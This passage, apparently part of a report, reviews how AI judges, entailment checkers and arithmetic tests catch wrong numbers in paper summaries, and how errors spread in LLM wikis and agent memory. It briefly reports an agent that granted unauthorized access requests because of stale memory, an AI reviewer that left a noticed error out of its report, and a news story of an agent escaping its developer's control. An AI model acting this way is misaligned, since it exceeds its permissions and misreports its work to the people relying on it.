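After finding the passage behind a number, the next step is to check whether the passage supports it. A person can often tell at a glance, but nobody has time to check thousands of summaries, so developers use AI models as judges. Simple arithmetic can catch some wrong numbers without a judge by showing that they are impossible.

### How an entailment model scores a sentence

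An entailment model compares two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. These three probabilities add up to 1. To check a summary, the software uses the paper as the premise and one sentence of the summary as the hypothesis.

Some tools also split the paper into sentences. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SummaC, which scores every sentence of the source against every sentence of the summary, keeps the highest support score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. If a summary's three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the average is 0.68, so the summary looks fairly well supported even though one sentence has little support.

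The model can also miss a wrong digit within a sentence. "The hazard ratio for hospital admission was 0.87" differs from the correct sentence about the heart failure trial only in the order of two digits. The model scores the sentence as a whole, and almost all of it matches. In ordinary prose, when two sentences match this closely, one usually does support the other. The model can similarly miss misattributed numbers, because "a trial of 620 patients" closely resembles a sentence in the paper about the 620 patients in each group.

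Splitting the summary into single claims helps, because the wrong number then gets its own score. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this on reference answers to 100 questions. They had an LLM paraphrase each answer and then add more errors in four steps, for example by moving a date from 4 July to 5 August. When six open models gave each answer one overall score, the scores' correlation with the level of error ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. Methods that split the answer into claims reached −0.82 to −0.87. The judges were small models that are now old, so the gap may be narrower for current ones.

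Choosing a cut-off for entailment scores is also hard. In Williams's study of trial summaries, GPT-4o's sentences had an average support score of only 0.16, so at most about a third of them can have scored above Williams's cut-off of 0.5. It seems unlikely that two thirds of the sentences were unsupported. The small entailment model probably had trouble with long trial records and with sentences that combined several facts.

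### Tests with altered numbers

Entailment models are popular because they are cheap. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a finding that MiniCheck, a checker with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on a standard benchmark at about a 400th of the cost. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that on about 3,000 claims from biographies, MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%.

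MiniCheck does much worse when the errors are in numbers. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested checkers on 1,500 one-sentence summaries of sentences from scientific papers. Some summaries were correct, and others had a wrong unit, a value at least ten times too large or too small, a number attached to the wrong thing, or an added claim. For example, "12 nM" became "12 mg/mL", and "92% conversion" became "9.2% conversion".

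Zhang used an F1 score to measure how well each checker recognized correct summaries. The score falls if a checker rejects correct summaries or accepts faulty ones. MiniCheck scored 0.71, GPT-5.5 0.96 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.98. A checker that accepted every summary would have scored 0.36.

Zhang's headline comparison, 0.295 for MiniCheck and 0.973 for Claude, makes the gap look larger than it is. It measures how well each checker named the type of error, but MiniCheck only answers yes or no. Zhang's rule for turning a "no" into a type of error could never produce the "ten times too large or too small" category, so MiniCheck could only score zero on it. Claude also had an advantage because it had chosen the labels counted as correct for the 140 items on which two other AI models disagreed. The labels seem sound overall, since human checking confirmed 47 out of 50.

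Checkers can also be too strict. Zhang trained a small model on the benchmark and then gave it correct summaries with converted units, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. It accepted 36.5% of them. After training on examples of such conversions, it accepted 98.2%.

Zhang's test was easy in one respect, because the checker saw only the relevant sentence, which contained at most three quantities. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) used real claims from fact-checking sites, with longer evidence. They made true claims false by altering their numbers, then asked models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often three of the models were right.

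| Change to the claim | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so still true | | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Random number of the same length | 100,000 → 423,823 | 89% | 97% | 79% |
| Wrong number in words | 12 → fifteen | 86% | 84% | 57% |
| Wrong rounded number | 1,025 → about 1,200 | 94% | 95% | 68% |
| Range that excludes the number | 25% → between 30% and 40% | 92% | 93% | 75% |
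| Minus sign added | 4% → −4% | 33% | 55% | 25% |

GPT-5 caught most of the altered numbers, but it also rejected about a quarter of the true claims, so it may have caught some of them only because it is strict. All three models did badly with minus signs, although only 51 claims tested this. A prompt with examples of altered numbers helped. With it, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering caught 88% of the added minus signs, up from 59%, but it accepted fewer of the true claims (63%, down from 72%).

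Wrong numbers are harder to catch when they are close to the right ones. *FinGround* (2026) describes a checker for financial answers. The checker caught only 71.4% of 50 claims in which the wrong value was within 5% of the true one. Most of the errors it missed were differences of 0.3 percentage points or less, or amounts of money off by 2%.

Finding an error is even harder for a judge that must search a whole paper without knowing which number to check. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 45 numerical errors in astrophysics papers, ranging from a changed second decimal to percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows the share of errors each model found when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and when given 978 lines of instructions.

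| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 56% | 80% | 13% |
| Detailed instructions | 79% | 80% | 58% |

These errors were inconsistencies within papers, not differences between a paper and its summary, so the rates don't apply directly to summaries. They do show that a vague request to check a document can be nearly useless with one model and work well with another. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports lower rates, but for smaller models and different errors. Its best AI reviewer found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. Overlooked numerical inconsistencies were among the main reasons for the misses. Sometimes the AI noted the error while reading but left it out of the final review.

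### What the judge should accept

A judge that does the arithmetic correctly can still reach the wrong verdict if nobody has told it how much imprecision to allow. In one example from *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Qwen-3.6-Plus calculated a difference of 278 but accepted a citation that gave it as 300, calling this "a reasonable approximation". In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B instead often marked claims as false if they involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding.

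A good prompt should also make clear that the right digits aren't enough. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, have an LLM judge grade each number in summaries of financial reports from 1 to 5. A value can get full marks only if it has the right metric, entity, unit and reporting period. Differences in format, such as commas, don't count against it. For a medical summary, the judge could apply the same rule by asking four questions about each number:

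| Question | Error in a summary of the heart failure trial |
|---|---|
| Is it the right measure? | 0.81, the risk ratio, given as the hazard ratio |
| Does it belong to the right group? | 620, the size of one group, given as the size of the trial |
| Is the unit right? | a fall of 5.3 percentage points given as a fall of 5.3% |
| Is the period right? | admissions in the first year given as admissions during the whole trial |

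Partial credit makes sense for comparing summarizing systems, but not for deciding whether to trust a number. A figure of 620 that earns three points out of five doesn't help a reader who wants to know the size of the trial. Zhou and colleagues are stricter with claims that combine a number and an explanation, such as "revenue rose by $25.7 million because of higher interest income". They grade the number, the explanation and the link between them separately, then give the claim the lowest of the three grades. Their grades correlated only moderately with human grades (0.31 to 0.63).

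Even with clear rules, a judge may miss a change that should alter its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges with several kinds of edits. When an edit should have made no difference, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When it should have changed the verdict, they changed it only 32% of the time on average. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 56% of the time. A judge can therefore look reliable in repeated tests because it is not sensitive enough to details.

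### More judges and repeated answers

Adding AI judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families that did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. The judges tended to make mistakes on the same items. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.44, the correction for clumped errors from the first section shows that nine judges are worth only about two independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0). The test counted a judge as mistaken when it disagreed with most human annotators about whether one sentence supports another, so some of these mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. Agreement might be better evidence that judges are right when they compare digits, but two models that extract data from the same paper also share many of their errors.

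Another approach is to ask the summarizing model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the paper doesn't report a dropout rate, the model might answer 8%, then 11.5%, then 9%, and the variation suggests that the numbers are invented. The question has to go into a new chat each time, because the model may repeat an earlier answer from the same chat. The software also has to pick tokens with some randomness. If it always picks the most likely token, the model will usually give the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

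Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question catches guesses much more reliably than misreadings. Suppose the model is guessing among five equally likely dropout rates. The chance that five answers all match is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose the columns of a table have shifted, and the model reads the same wrong cell 95% of the time. The chance that all five answers give that wrong number is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

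*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the second kind a self-consistent error, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. These errors are likely whenever the cause, such as a garbled table, is the same in every attempt. Repeated sampling therefore mainly detects fabricated numbers and is a poor test for misattributed ones, which seem to be more common when the model has the full text.

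### Arithmetic that needs no judge

A few lines of code can find impossible combinations of numbers, and code is better suited to this than an entailment model. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of MiniCheck, was right about only 51.3% of claims that required arithmetic, which is close to chance. Running code also helps LLM judges. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues when it couldn't run code, and 91% when it could write and run programs.

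The best-known arithmetic checks come from psychology, where researchers built them to find errors in published papers. One of them, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), tests whether an average is possible for a given number of people. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the total must be a whole number. A mean of 3.47 is impossible because it would require a total of 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50.

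With 20 people, only one in five two-decimal means is possible, so GRIM would catch about 80% of means that a model invented at random. The test weakens as the sample grows, and with 100 people or more every two-decimal mean is possible. The same check works for percentages. In the heart failure trial, 137 of 620 patients is 22.1% and 138 is 22.3%, so a summary that gave 22.2% for the drug group must be wrong. About 38% of one-decimal percentages are impossible for a group of 620. But an incorrect figure of 23.1% would pass, because it corresponds to 143 patients.

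An impossible mean can have an innocent explanation. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, a total of 66 from the other 19 gives a mean of 3.47. GRIM also doesn't apply in this simple form if each person's score is an average of several answers.

Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, for example "*t*(28) = 2.20, p = 0.036". The first two numbers determine the third, so statcheck can recalculate the p-value and compare it with the reported one. If a summary gave the p-value as 0.36, statcheck would flag it, and a reader might guess that the decimal point had moved. Statcheck would also flag 0.018 at first, but that value would be correct if the researchers had used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value. Statcheck cannot check a summary that gives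 only the p-value, because it needs the test statistic and degrees of freedom for the calculation.

Medical papers more often report a ratio with a confidence interval, and these three numbers can be checked against each other. Researchers usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the estimate lies exactly in the middle. On the ordinary scale, the estimate is then the geometric mean of the two limits:

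estimate ≈ √(lower limit × upper limit).

For the heart failure trial, the geometric mean of the limits is √(0.62 × 0.97) = 0.78, which matches the hazard ratio. If a summary gave a hazard ratio of 0.78 with limits of 0.70 and 0.97, the geometric mean would be 0.82. Rounding can't explain the difference, because limits that round to 0.70 and 0.97 have a geometric mean between 0.819 and 0.829. At least one of the three numbers is probably wrong, although the check doesn't show which. For a difference, such as 5.3 percentage points, the check uses the ordinary average of the limits instead.

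Given the correct limits, this check would reject a hazard ratio of 0.87. It would also reject 0.81, the trial's risk ratio, which value matching would accept if the paper also reported it. However, some statistical methods produce intervals that aren't symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so a mismatch suggests an error but doesn't prove one. The check also needs an interval, and the faulty summary in the first section left it out, so there would be nothing to compare its 0.87 with.

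None of these checks can catch invented numbers that are consistent with each other. Suppose a model makes up a hazard ratio of 0.74, with confidence limits of 0.60 and 0.91 and a p-value of 0.005. The geometric mean of the limits is 0.74 and the interval implies a p-value of 0.005, so the numbers pass. Checking for implausibly large or small numbers would probably not help much either. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 false answers to numerical questions in a hallucination benchmark and found that most had the same number of digits as the right answer. The benchmark's developers had deliberately prompted a model to hallucinate, so spontaneous errors may differ.

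A failed check can also expose a mistake in the paper itself. If the paper printed limits of 0.70 and 0.97 by mistake, a faithful summary would copy them and fail. The wrong penalty in the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues is one such error. When a check fails, the next step is to compare the number with the one in the paper. If the paper gives the same number, the summary is faithful, but a reader still shouldn't rely on the number.

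### What human readers miss

Researchers usually test automatic checkers against human grades, but human graders overlook errors too, especially when they give one grade to a whole summary. The usual definition of a faithful summary requires every sentence to be faithful, so the summary's grade should equal the grade of its worst sentence.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human grades follow this rule. They took four collections of summaries that people had graded as faithful or unfaithful, and had five LLM judges score each sentence separately. In two of the collections, the human grades matched the average sentence score better than the worst one with all five judges. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. Graders seem to pass a summary when most of it is right.

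The researchers also looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator compared 78 of the flagged sentences with the sources and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unfaithful. The errors included swapped names, exaggerated claims and stray text from web pages. Zhang and colleagues don't count wrong numbers separately, but graders are probably at least as likely to miss a wrong digit as these other errors, because it barely changes the overall impression of a summary.

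This finding weakens some of the evidence for cheap checkers. The benchmark on which MiniCheck matched GPT-4 includes two of the four collections, and in those a checker that misses a faulty sentence is scored as correct if the human graders missed it too. The finding also means that anyone measuring numerical accuracy should have people mark each number instead of grading whole summaries as Williams did.

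Readers who don't have the source in front of them are even less likely to notice an error. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, January 2026), 69 people who knew machine learning well, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, rated abstracts of machine learning papers. People wrote some of the abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote others from the full paper, and the same model edited the rest.

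The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts involved an LLM, although they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the ones written entirely by the LLM lowest. They did not check the abstracts against the papers. The result is worrying because most of an AI editor's rewrites in Kaliutau's audit showed a possible change of meaning, so editing can make a text more convincing but less accurate.

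### Which checks to run first, and what they cost

It makes sense to run the easiest checks first and have people check only the numbers still in doubt. If a summary credits a number to another paper, a reference checker can first check whether the paper exists.

| Step | Check | Mainly finds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the paper for each number, allowing only for rounding | fabricated and distorted numbers | almost nothing |
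| 2 | Test means, percentages, p-values and intervals | impossible numbers, including the authors' own | almost nothing |
| 3 | Give an LLM judge each number with its passage and the four questions | misattributed numbers | cents per document |
| 4 | Have a person compare numbers with the paper | what the other checks flagged or missed | perhaps a minute per number |

A number that fails the first step may still be correct, because the model may have calculated it, so it should go to the judge along with the calculation. In the third step, a program that compares the context of each number can give a second opinion. Repeated sampling is most useful when there is no text to search, such as when a model has answered from memory, but five answers cost five times as much as one.

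Katwe and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-4 as a judge at $0.15 per document. Checking 50 summaries would cost $7.50, so there is little reason to use a less accurate entailment model to save money. Checking 2.5 million papers, the number in the largest audit of references, would cost $375,000, or about $940 with a checker that cost a 400th as much. At that scale, it could be worth using the cheaper checker to find suspicious sentences and an LLM judge to check those sentences and every number.

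People's time is the largest expense. Suppose 50 summaries contain 1,000 numbers, 20 of them wrong, and a judge catches 90% of the wrong numbers while flagging 3% of the right ones. It flags 18 wrong numbers and about 29 right ones, and misses two wrong ones. At a minute each, a person can check the roughly 47 flagged numbers in less than an hour, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 1,000. If the errors were all near misses and the judge caught only 71%, as in *FinGround*, it would miss about six.

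A person should therefore also check the most important numbers, even if nothing has flagged them. In a trial summary, these would be the sample size and the main result with its confidence interval. *FinGround* recommends that people verify every number when a small error could have serious consequences. That would apply to a meta-analysis, where one wrong digit can change the conclusion.

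## How wrong numbers persist in personal notes and AI memory

A wrong number in a summary does limited harm if someone reads the summary once and throws it away. But people now have AI systems store notes on papers, so that the person or the system can later consult the notes instead of the papers. One wrong number in such a collection, called a *knowledge base*, can affect every answer that draws on it.

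### Karpathy's LLM wiki

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted *LLM Wiki*, a short description of a personal wiki that a language model writes and maintains (Karpathy, 2026). In his design, the user keeps a folder of source files, such as articles and papers, which the model reads but never changes. The model writes a separate folder of linked pages, with summaries, topics and comparisons, and follows a file of instructions on how to organize them.

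When the user adds a paper, the model writes a summary page and may update 10 to 15 other pages. When the user asks a question, the model answers from the wiki with citations, and the user can save a good answer as a new page. The model also periodically checks the whole wiki for contradictions between pages, outdated claims, missing links and gaps.

Karpathy argues that ordinary tools search the uploaded files again for every question, so they never build on earlier work, while a wiki keeps the connections between documents. People usually abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, but a model can take over this tedious work and update 15 files in one pass.

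*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It compared a version of Karpathy's wiki with seven other methods, all using the same language model. In a test on the works of five Chinese prose writers, the wiki scored 55.4% on questions that depended on four or more documents, against 46.5% for the best other method. On questions that depended on only one document, it scored 76.0% against 78.3%. Ming and colleagues think the wiki scored lower on single-document questions because condensing a document into wiki pages can drop fine detail. If so, a wiki of research papers could lose details such as the confidence interval of a single trial.

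The wiki could also preserve the model's mistakes. Karpathy's list of periodic checks includes looking for contradictions between pages, but not comparing each page with the source it summarizes. One commenter under the post worried that hallucinations would gradually become "ground truth" as the model rewrites pages, and suggested tying claims to exact quotations from the source files. Another described a wiki where, if a source flatly contradicts an existing page, no new material is accepted until the owner resolves the conflict. That rule would expose a wrong number only if a source added later had the right one.

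Karpathy prefers to add one source at a time and read the summaries, which should catch some errors. He also says users can add many sources at once with less supervision.

In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes using such a wiki for his newsletter. Its more than 1,440 pages draw on his archive since 2020 and news stories he saves each morning. He calls it the most useful productivity tool he tried that year. While covering a complicated story about an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control, he reread the wiki's page before writing or recording a podcast. He also opened the original sources to make sure he wasn't about to repeat a hallucination.

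Newton finds that the wiki needs almost constant maintenance. For example, pages that grow too long have to be compacted, which is another step where the model can drop a "roughly" or add false precision.

### How a wrong number gains support

Suppose a researcher adds the hypothetical heart failure trial to a wiki, and the model writes its hazard ratio as 0.87 instead of 0.78.

| Stage | What happens in the wiki |
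|---|---|
| Storage | The trial's page gives the hazard ratio as 0.87 and links to the paper. |
| Loss of the source | The model updates the drug's page with "a 13% lower hazard of admission" and links to the trial's page instead of the paper. |
| Reuse | The researcher asks for a comparison of heart failure drugs. The answer ranks this drug last, and the researcher files it as a new page. |
| Apparent confirmation | Months later, the researcher asks how well the drug works. The model finds three pages that agree. |

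The three pages all depend on one reading of the paper, so their agreement doesn't make the number more likely to be right.

A check for contradictions won't find this error, because the pages are consistent with each other. Searching the wiki for "0.87" will miss the second page, which contains 13%, and the third, which contains only a ranking.

A wiki could easily hold many such errors. Karpathy says a simple index of pages works well for about 100 sources. If the model takes 20 numbers from each source and gets 1.5% of them wrong, a wiki of that size will start with about 30 wrong numbers.

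How often this happens to real users is unclear. None of the studies discussed here counted invented or altered study figures in a personal knowledge base. They tested only parts of the process, mostly with conversations, general-knowledge claims and simulated tasks. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known error in one page of a knowledge base, letting people use the knowledge base normally for a few months, and then counting the pages the error had spread to.

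### A relay of unsupported claims

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested what happens to a claim when models repeatedly pass it on. They took claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted and sent each one through five stages. At each stage, a model received the previous model's text and wrote "a concise verified summary" for the next, though it had no evidence to check the text against.

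In one version, the same model handled all five stages. Cao and Dou ran this version with each of five small open models and combined the results. In the other version, each of the five models handled one stage, always in the same order. They then ran both versions again with a provenance record attached to each claim, listing its source, its evidence, the stages it had passed through and whether it had any support.

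An entailment model compared the final text with the original claim:

| Result after five stages | One model, text only | One model, with provenance | Five models, text only | Five models, with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Information added | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Only part of the claim left | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
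| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Claim lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

When one model handled every stage, a quarter of the claims were no longer equivalent after the first stage, and the next four stages together altered only another 12%. In the relay with five models, the share of equivalent claims fell from 79% to 42% at a single stage, when Mistral 7B took over from Llama 3.1 8B. The low final figure may therefore reflect one error-prone model more than the mixing of models. The models always ran in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

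The claims had no support to begin with, so an "equivalent" result means that an unsupported claim survived intact, not that the claim is correct. Provenance helped these claims survive, but the label marking them as unsupported survived too, so a later reader could know not to rely on them.

A personal wiki wouldn't have such a reliable label. Cao and Dou knew in advance that their claims lacked support, but a model that misread 0.78 as 0.87 would probably record the number as supported and cite the right paper. The record would be useful only if someone checked the number against the paper.

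The size of the improvement may also depend on the format. The models in the provenance version had to fill in a form with a field for the claim, which makes it easy to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. In the mixed relay, the first three models seem to have copied it, because their outputs showed no measurable change. Cao and Dou didn't test the form without the provenance.

When one model handled all five stages, 84% to 94% of the outputs at each stage reproduced the whole record correctly. If failures at different stages were independent, about 60% of claims would have had a correct record at every stage. The true share could be from 52% to 84%, depending on how often the failures affected the same claims.

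The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the claims weren't study results. A leading model would presumably change fewer of them. But the experiment suggests that asking for a "verified" summary is no protection when the model has nothing to check.

### When a tentative remark becomes a fact

Chatbots and AI agents can also keep a memory of their conversations. Many memory products use *consolidation*, in which a language model rewrites a conversation as short statements and stores them. In the next conversation, the model may use a statement without the words that originally surrounded it.

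Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, between April and June 2026. In the part of the study without an attacker, someone mentions early in a long conversation that a colleague called Alice is an administrator. The conversation moves on to other topics, and Alice later loses all access except viewing files. An AI agent then has to decide which of her requests to grant.

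Mem0 and LangMem both turned a passing remark into a flat statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator. If the conversation later mentioned the change, they updated the memory, and the agent granted none of 16 unauthorized requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, they kept the old statement with nothing to show its age, and the agent granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

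The same thing could easily happen to a study figure. A researcher might tell a chatbot, "I think the trial had about 1,200 patients, going by the conference abstract." If the memory product stores "The trial had 1,200 patients", it has removed the doubt, the source and any sign that the number was rounded. Even if the final paper reports 1,240, the memory will keep the old figure unless someone tells the chatbot about the change.

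Kwon wrote the scenarios by hand and used only four conversations for each condition, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how often. An access decision also differs from a research summary, where a reader may notice that a round number looks approximate.

The more reassuring half of the result, that the products accept corrections made in the same conversation, may not hold in longer use. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, report how several products did on HaluMem, a test with about 30,000 turns of dialogue from 20 users. One part measures whether the product updates its memory when the facts change:

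| Product | Correct updates | Missed updates | Hallucinated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 25.50% | 74.02% | 0.45% |
| Memobase | 5.20% | 94.25% | 0.55% |
| Supermemory | 16.37% | 82.47% | 1.15% |
| Zep | 47.28% | 52.31% | 0.42% |

Mem0 missed about three quarters of the updates in HaluMem, although it had handled the correction in all four of Kwon's conversations. HaluMem is much larger, so it is probably the better guide. All four products rarely made up an update. On these figures, a wrong number in an AI's memory is much more likely to persist because the product misses the correction than because it invents another number.

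Yang and colleagues also give examples of storage errors. One memory system put Voltaire among the French writers of the 17th century, though the source text listed him in the 18th. Another kept a song's American chart position but dropped its British one. Even one of the examples they present as faithful adds a small detail, placing an Australian air base "near Edinburgh" when the input gave only the base's name and its distance from Adelaide.

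Once a wrong statement is in memory, it can look like evidence for a wrong answer. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined errors in which an AI answered a question although the conversation didn't contain enough evidence, and traced 97.7% of them to what the system had written into memory. For questions that the conversation did answer, 63.8% of the errors came from retrieval, such as missing the right memory.

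The 97.7% is a share of errors and doesn't show how common errors are. Ha and colleagues also assigned each error to the earliest step that had failed, which raises storage's share because storage comes first. Still, it makes sense that a model would fail to say "I don't know" when its own notes appear to contain the answer.

### Errors that survive contrary evidence

Some AI agents keep a single running summary, which the model rewrites after every step using the previous summary and the latest observation. A wiki page that the model revises with each new paper works similarly. The model should use the new evidence to correct old errors, but it may copy them instead.

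In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed two such errors in a simulated household. The agent's summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent's observations repeatedly showed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but repeated the error about the pot.

Later updates made the location wrong again. The claim about the pot persisted through several more updates, then became vague and disappeared. The model never recorded that the pot was empty. Anyone who read only the last summary might have thought the model had corrected the mistake.

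This single case shows that a model can process a correct source and still leave the notes wrong, and that a correction may not last. It doesn't show that such errors are common or that leading models make them, because Choi and colleagues picked out the case afterwards and the agent used a model with only 3 billion parameters.

The researcher might add to the wiki a review article that correctly gives the trial's hazard ratio as 0.78. The model could cite the review on the drug's page but leave "a 13% lower hazard" in place, which would make the page look better supported.

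### Why deleting the first entry isn't enough

A stored error can also lead the model to write new entries that contain it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied this in AI agents that performed simulated household, shopping and science tasks. The agents could keep logs of their actions, as well as rules that a model inferred from the logs. If a bad rule leads to a bad action, the action goes into the log, and the model may infer the same rule from it again.

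In an experiment published in October 2026, the model wrote guidance for each task from the logs. The agent either discarded the guidance afterwards or stored it for later tasks.

| Model and task | Success when discarding guidance | Success when storing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
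| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance made results worse every time, especially for the weaker model. Copied errors are one possible reason, but the guidance may also have been irrelevant to later tasks or displaced more useful material.

Wang and colleagues looked for copied errors more directly by flagging rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings they examined, a rule was more likely to be flagged if the model had derived it from the results of another flagged rule. This association doesn't prove that errors were copied, since the agents may have used both rules on difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many rules were in each group.

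The argument about deletion doesn't depend on these results. Let *D* be the set of stored entries that descend from a faulty one, and let *R* be the set of entries that someone deletes. The descendants that remain are

*D* \ *R*,

which means everything in *D* that isn't also in *R*. If *R* contains only the original entry, all of its descendants remain, because each one is a separate piece of text.

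In the example, the researcher might correct 0.87 to 0.78 on the trial's page. The drug's page would still give a 13% reduction, and the comparison would still rank the drug last. The next check might reveal that a hazard ratio of 0.78 doesn't match a 13% reduction. But the model would have one correct page and two wrong ones, and might change the correct one.

Deleting the trial's page could be even worse, because no page would then contradict the other two. If the model later replaced the missing page, it could work backwards from the 13% and write 0.87 again.

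A better procedure is to find every page that used the number and rewrite each one from the paper. Karpathy's design makes this somewhat easier because it keeps a log of additions and the user can store the wiki in a version-control system, which records every change. If the user saves a version after each new source, the history will show the 10 to 15 pages that the model changed when it first read the trial. It won't necessarily show which later answers relied on those pages, so each new page needs to list the pages and sources it used.

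### Comparing the remedies

The remedies act at different points, and none of them makes the others unnecessary.

| Remedy | Main benefit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original wording | preserves hedges, labels and exact values | a real quotation from the wrong part of the paper |
| Link each number to its source | lets a reader check it quickly | any number whose link nobody follows |
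| Check before storage | stops an error before it has descendants | errors that the checker also makes |
| Keep an error log | prevents repeated mistakes | mistakes that nobody has noticed |
| Discard summaries after use | prevents reuse of a faulty summary | a new mistake in each new reading |

Kwon recommends keeping tentative remarks tentative, because a model can easily ignore a warning label beside a confident statement. The supporting measurements come mostly from tests with deliberately planted claims, so they don't show how much this would help with ordinary notes. For a trial result, the wiki could store the paper's own sentence, so that later pages can copy the number from it instead of from a paraphrase.

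One source link for a whole page is not very useful once the page is long. Newton's page on Meta, for example, has more than 12,000 words and 1,300 links to other pages. Each number needs its own link to the table or sentence in the paper, rather than to another wiki page. Links also need checking. In the wikis that Ming and colleagues built, badly formed source references made up 19% to 29% of the errors the system detected.

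For a calculated number, the page should also record the calculation, such as "22% lower hazard, calculated as 1 − 0.78". If the 0.78 turned out to be wrong, a program could then find the 22% that came from it, even though the digits are different.

A wrong number is easiest to catch before the model has copied it anywhere. In a shopping test by Wang and colleagues, agents that stored rules succeeded 38.7% of the time without a check and 46.0% when GPT-5.5 approved each rule first. But when the researchers gave the approved rules to agents that normally discarded their guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. So a check can improve stored summaries, but going back to the original records may still work better. These were single comparisons with no estimate of uncertainty.

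Yang and colleagues used a checker to train a model rather than to approve its updates. The checker checks whether an update leaves out new information, damages old information or adds something unsupported. After training, 8.08% of the model's updates had a serious omission, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% contained a hallucination. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, made these judgments, so the very low rates could partly reflect errors it missed.

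The check has to compare the new entry with the original paper. In Ming and colleagues' system, an unsupported fact is one that doesn't appear in the "source digest", which seems to be a shortened version of the source. If the digest already contained 0.87, a page with the same number would pass.

**Error logs.** The same system keeps a log that Ming and colleagues call an Error Book. When the system detects a mistake, it records the likely cause, adds a rule based on that cause to the instructions for future pages, and later checks whether the mistake has gone. If a model kept giving the size of one group as the size of the trial, the rule might be "Report the total number of patients assigned to all groups, and quote the sentence that gives it."

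Without the Error Book, the wiki's scores on three sets of questions fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100. But much of the Error Book's work has nothing to do with numbers. Links to pages that didn't exist made up 29% to 64% of the detected errors, while unsupported facts made up only 6% to 13%. The true share of unsupported facts could be higher, because they are much easier to miss than broken links, all of which a program can find.

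The most drastic remedy is to discard summaries, keep only the papers, and write a new summary whenever someone needs one. Across nine combinations of models and tasks in one study, agents that kept logs but discarded their guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that relied on stored rules. However, Karpathy wanted to avoid going back to the papers each time, and his objection still applies to questions that span many documents. The study's tasks were also very different from collecting trial results.

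As a sensible compromise, Newton uses the wiki to refresh his memory and find the right documents, but relies on the documents for the facts. Checking the 30 numbers in an article takes perhaps half an hour, compared with about 33 hours for all 2,000 in a wiki of 100 papers.

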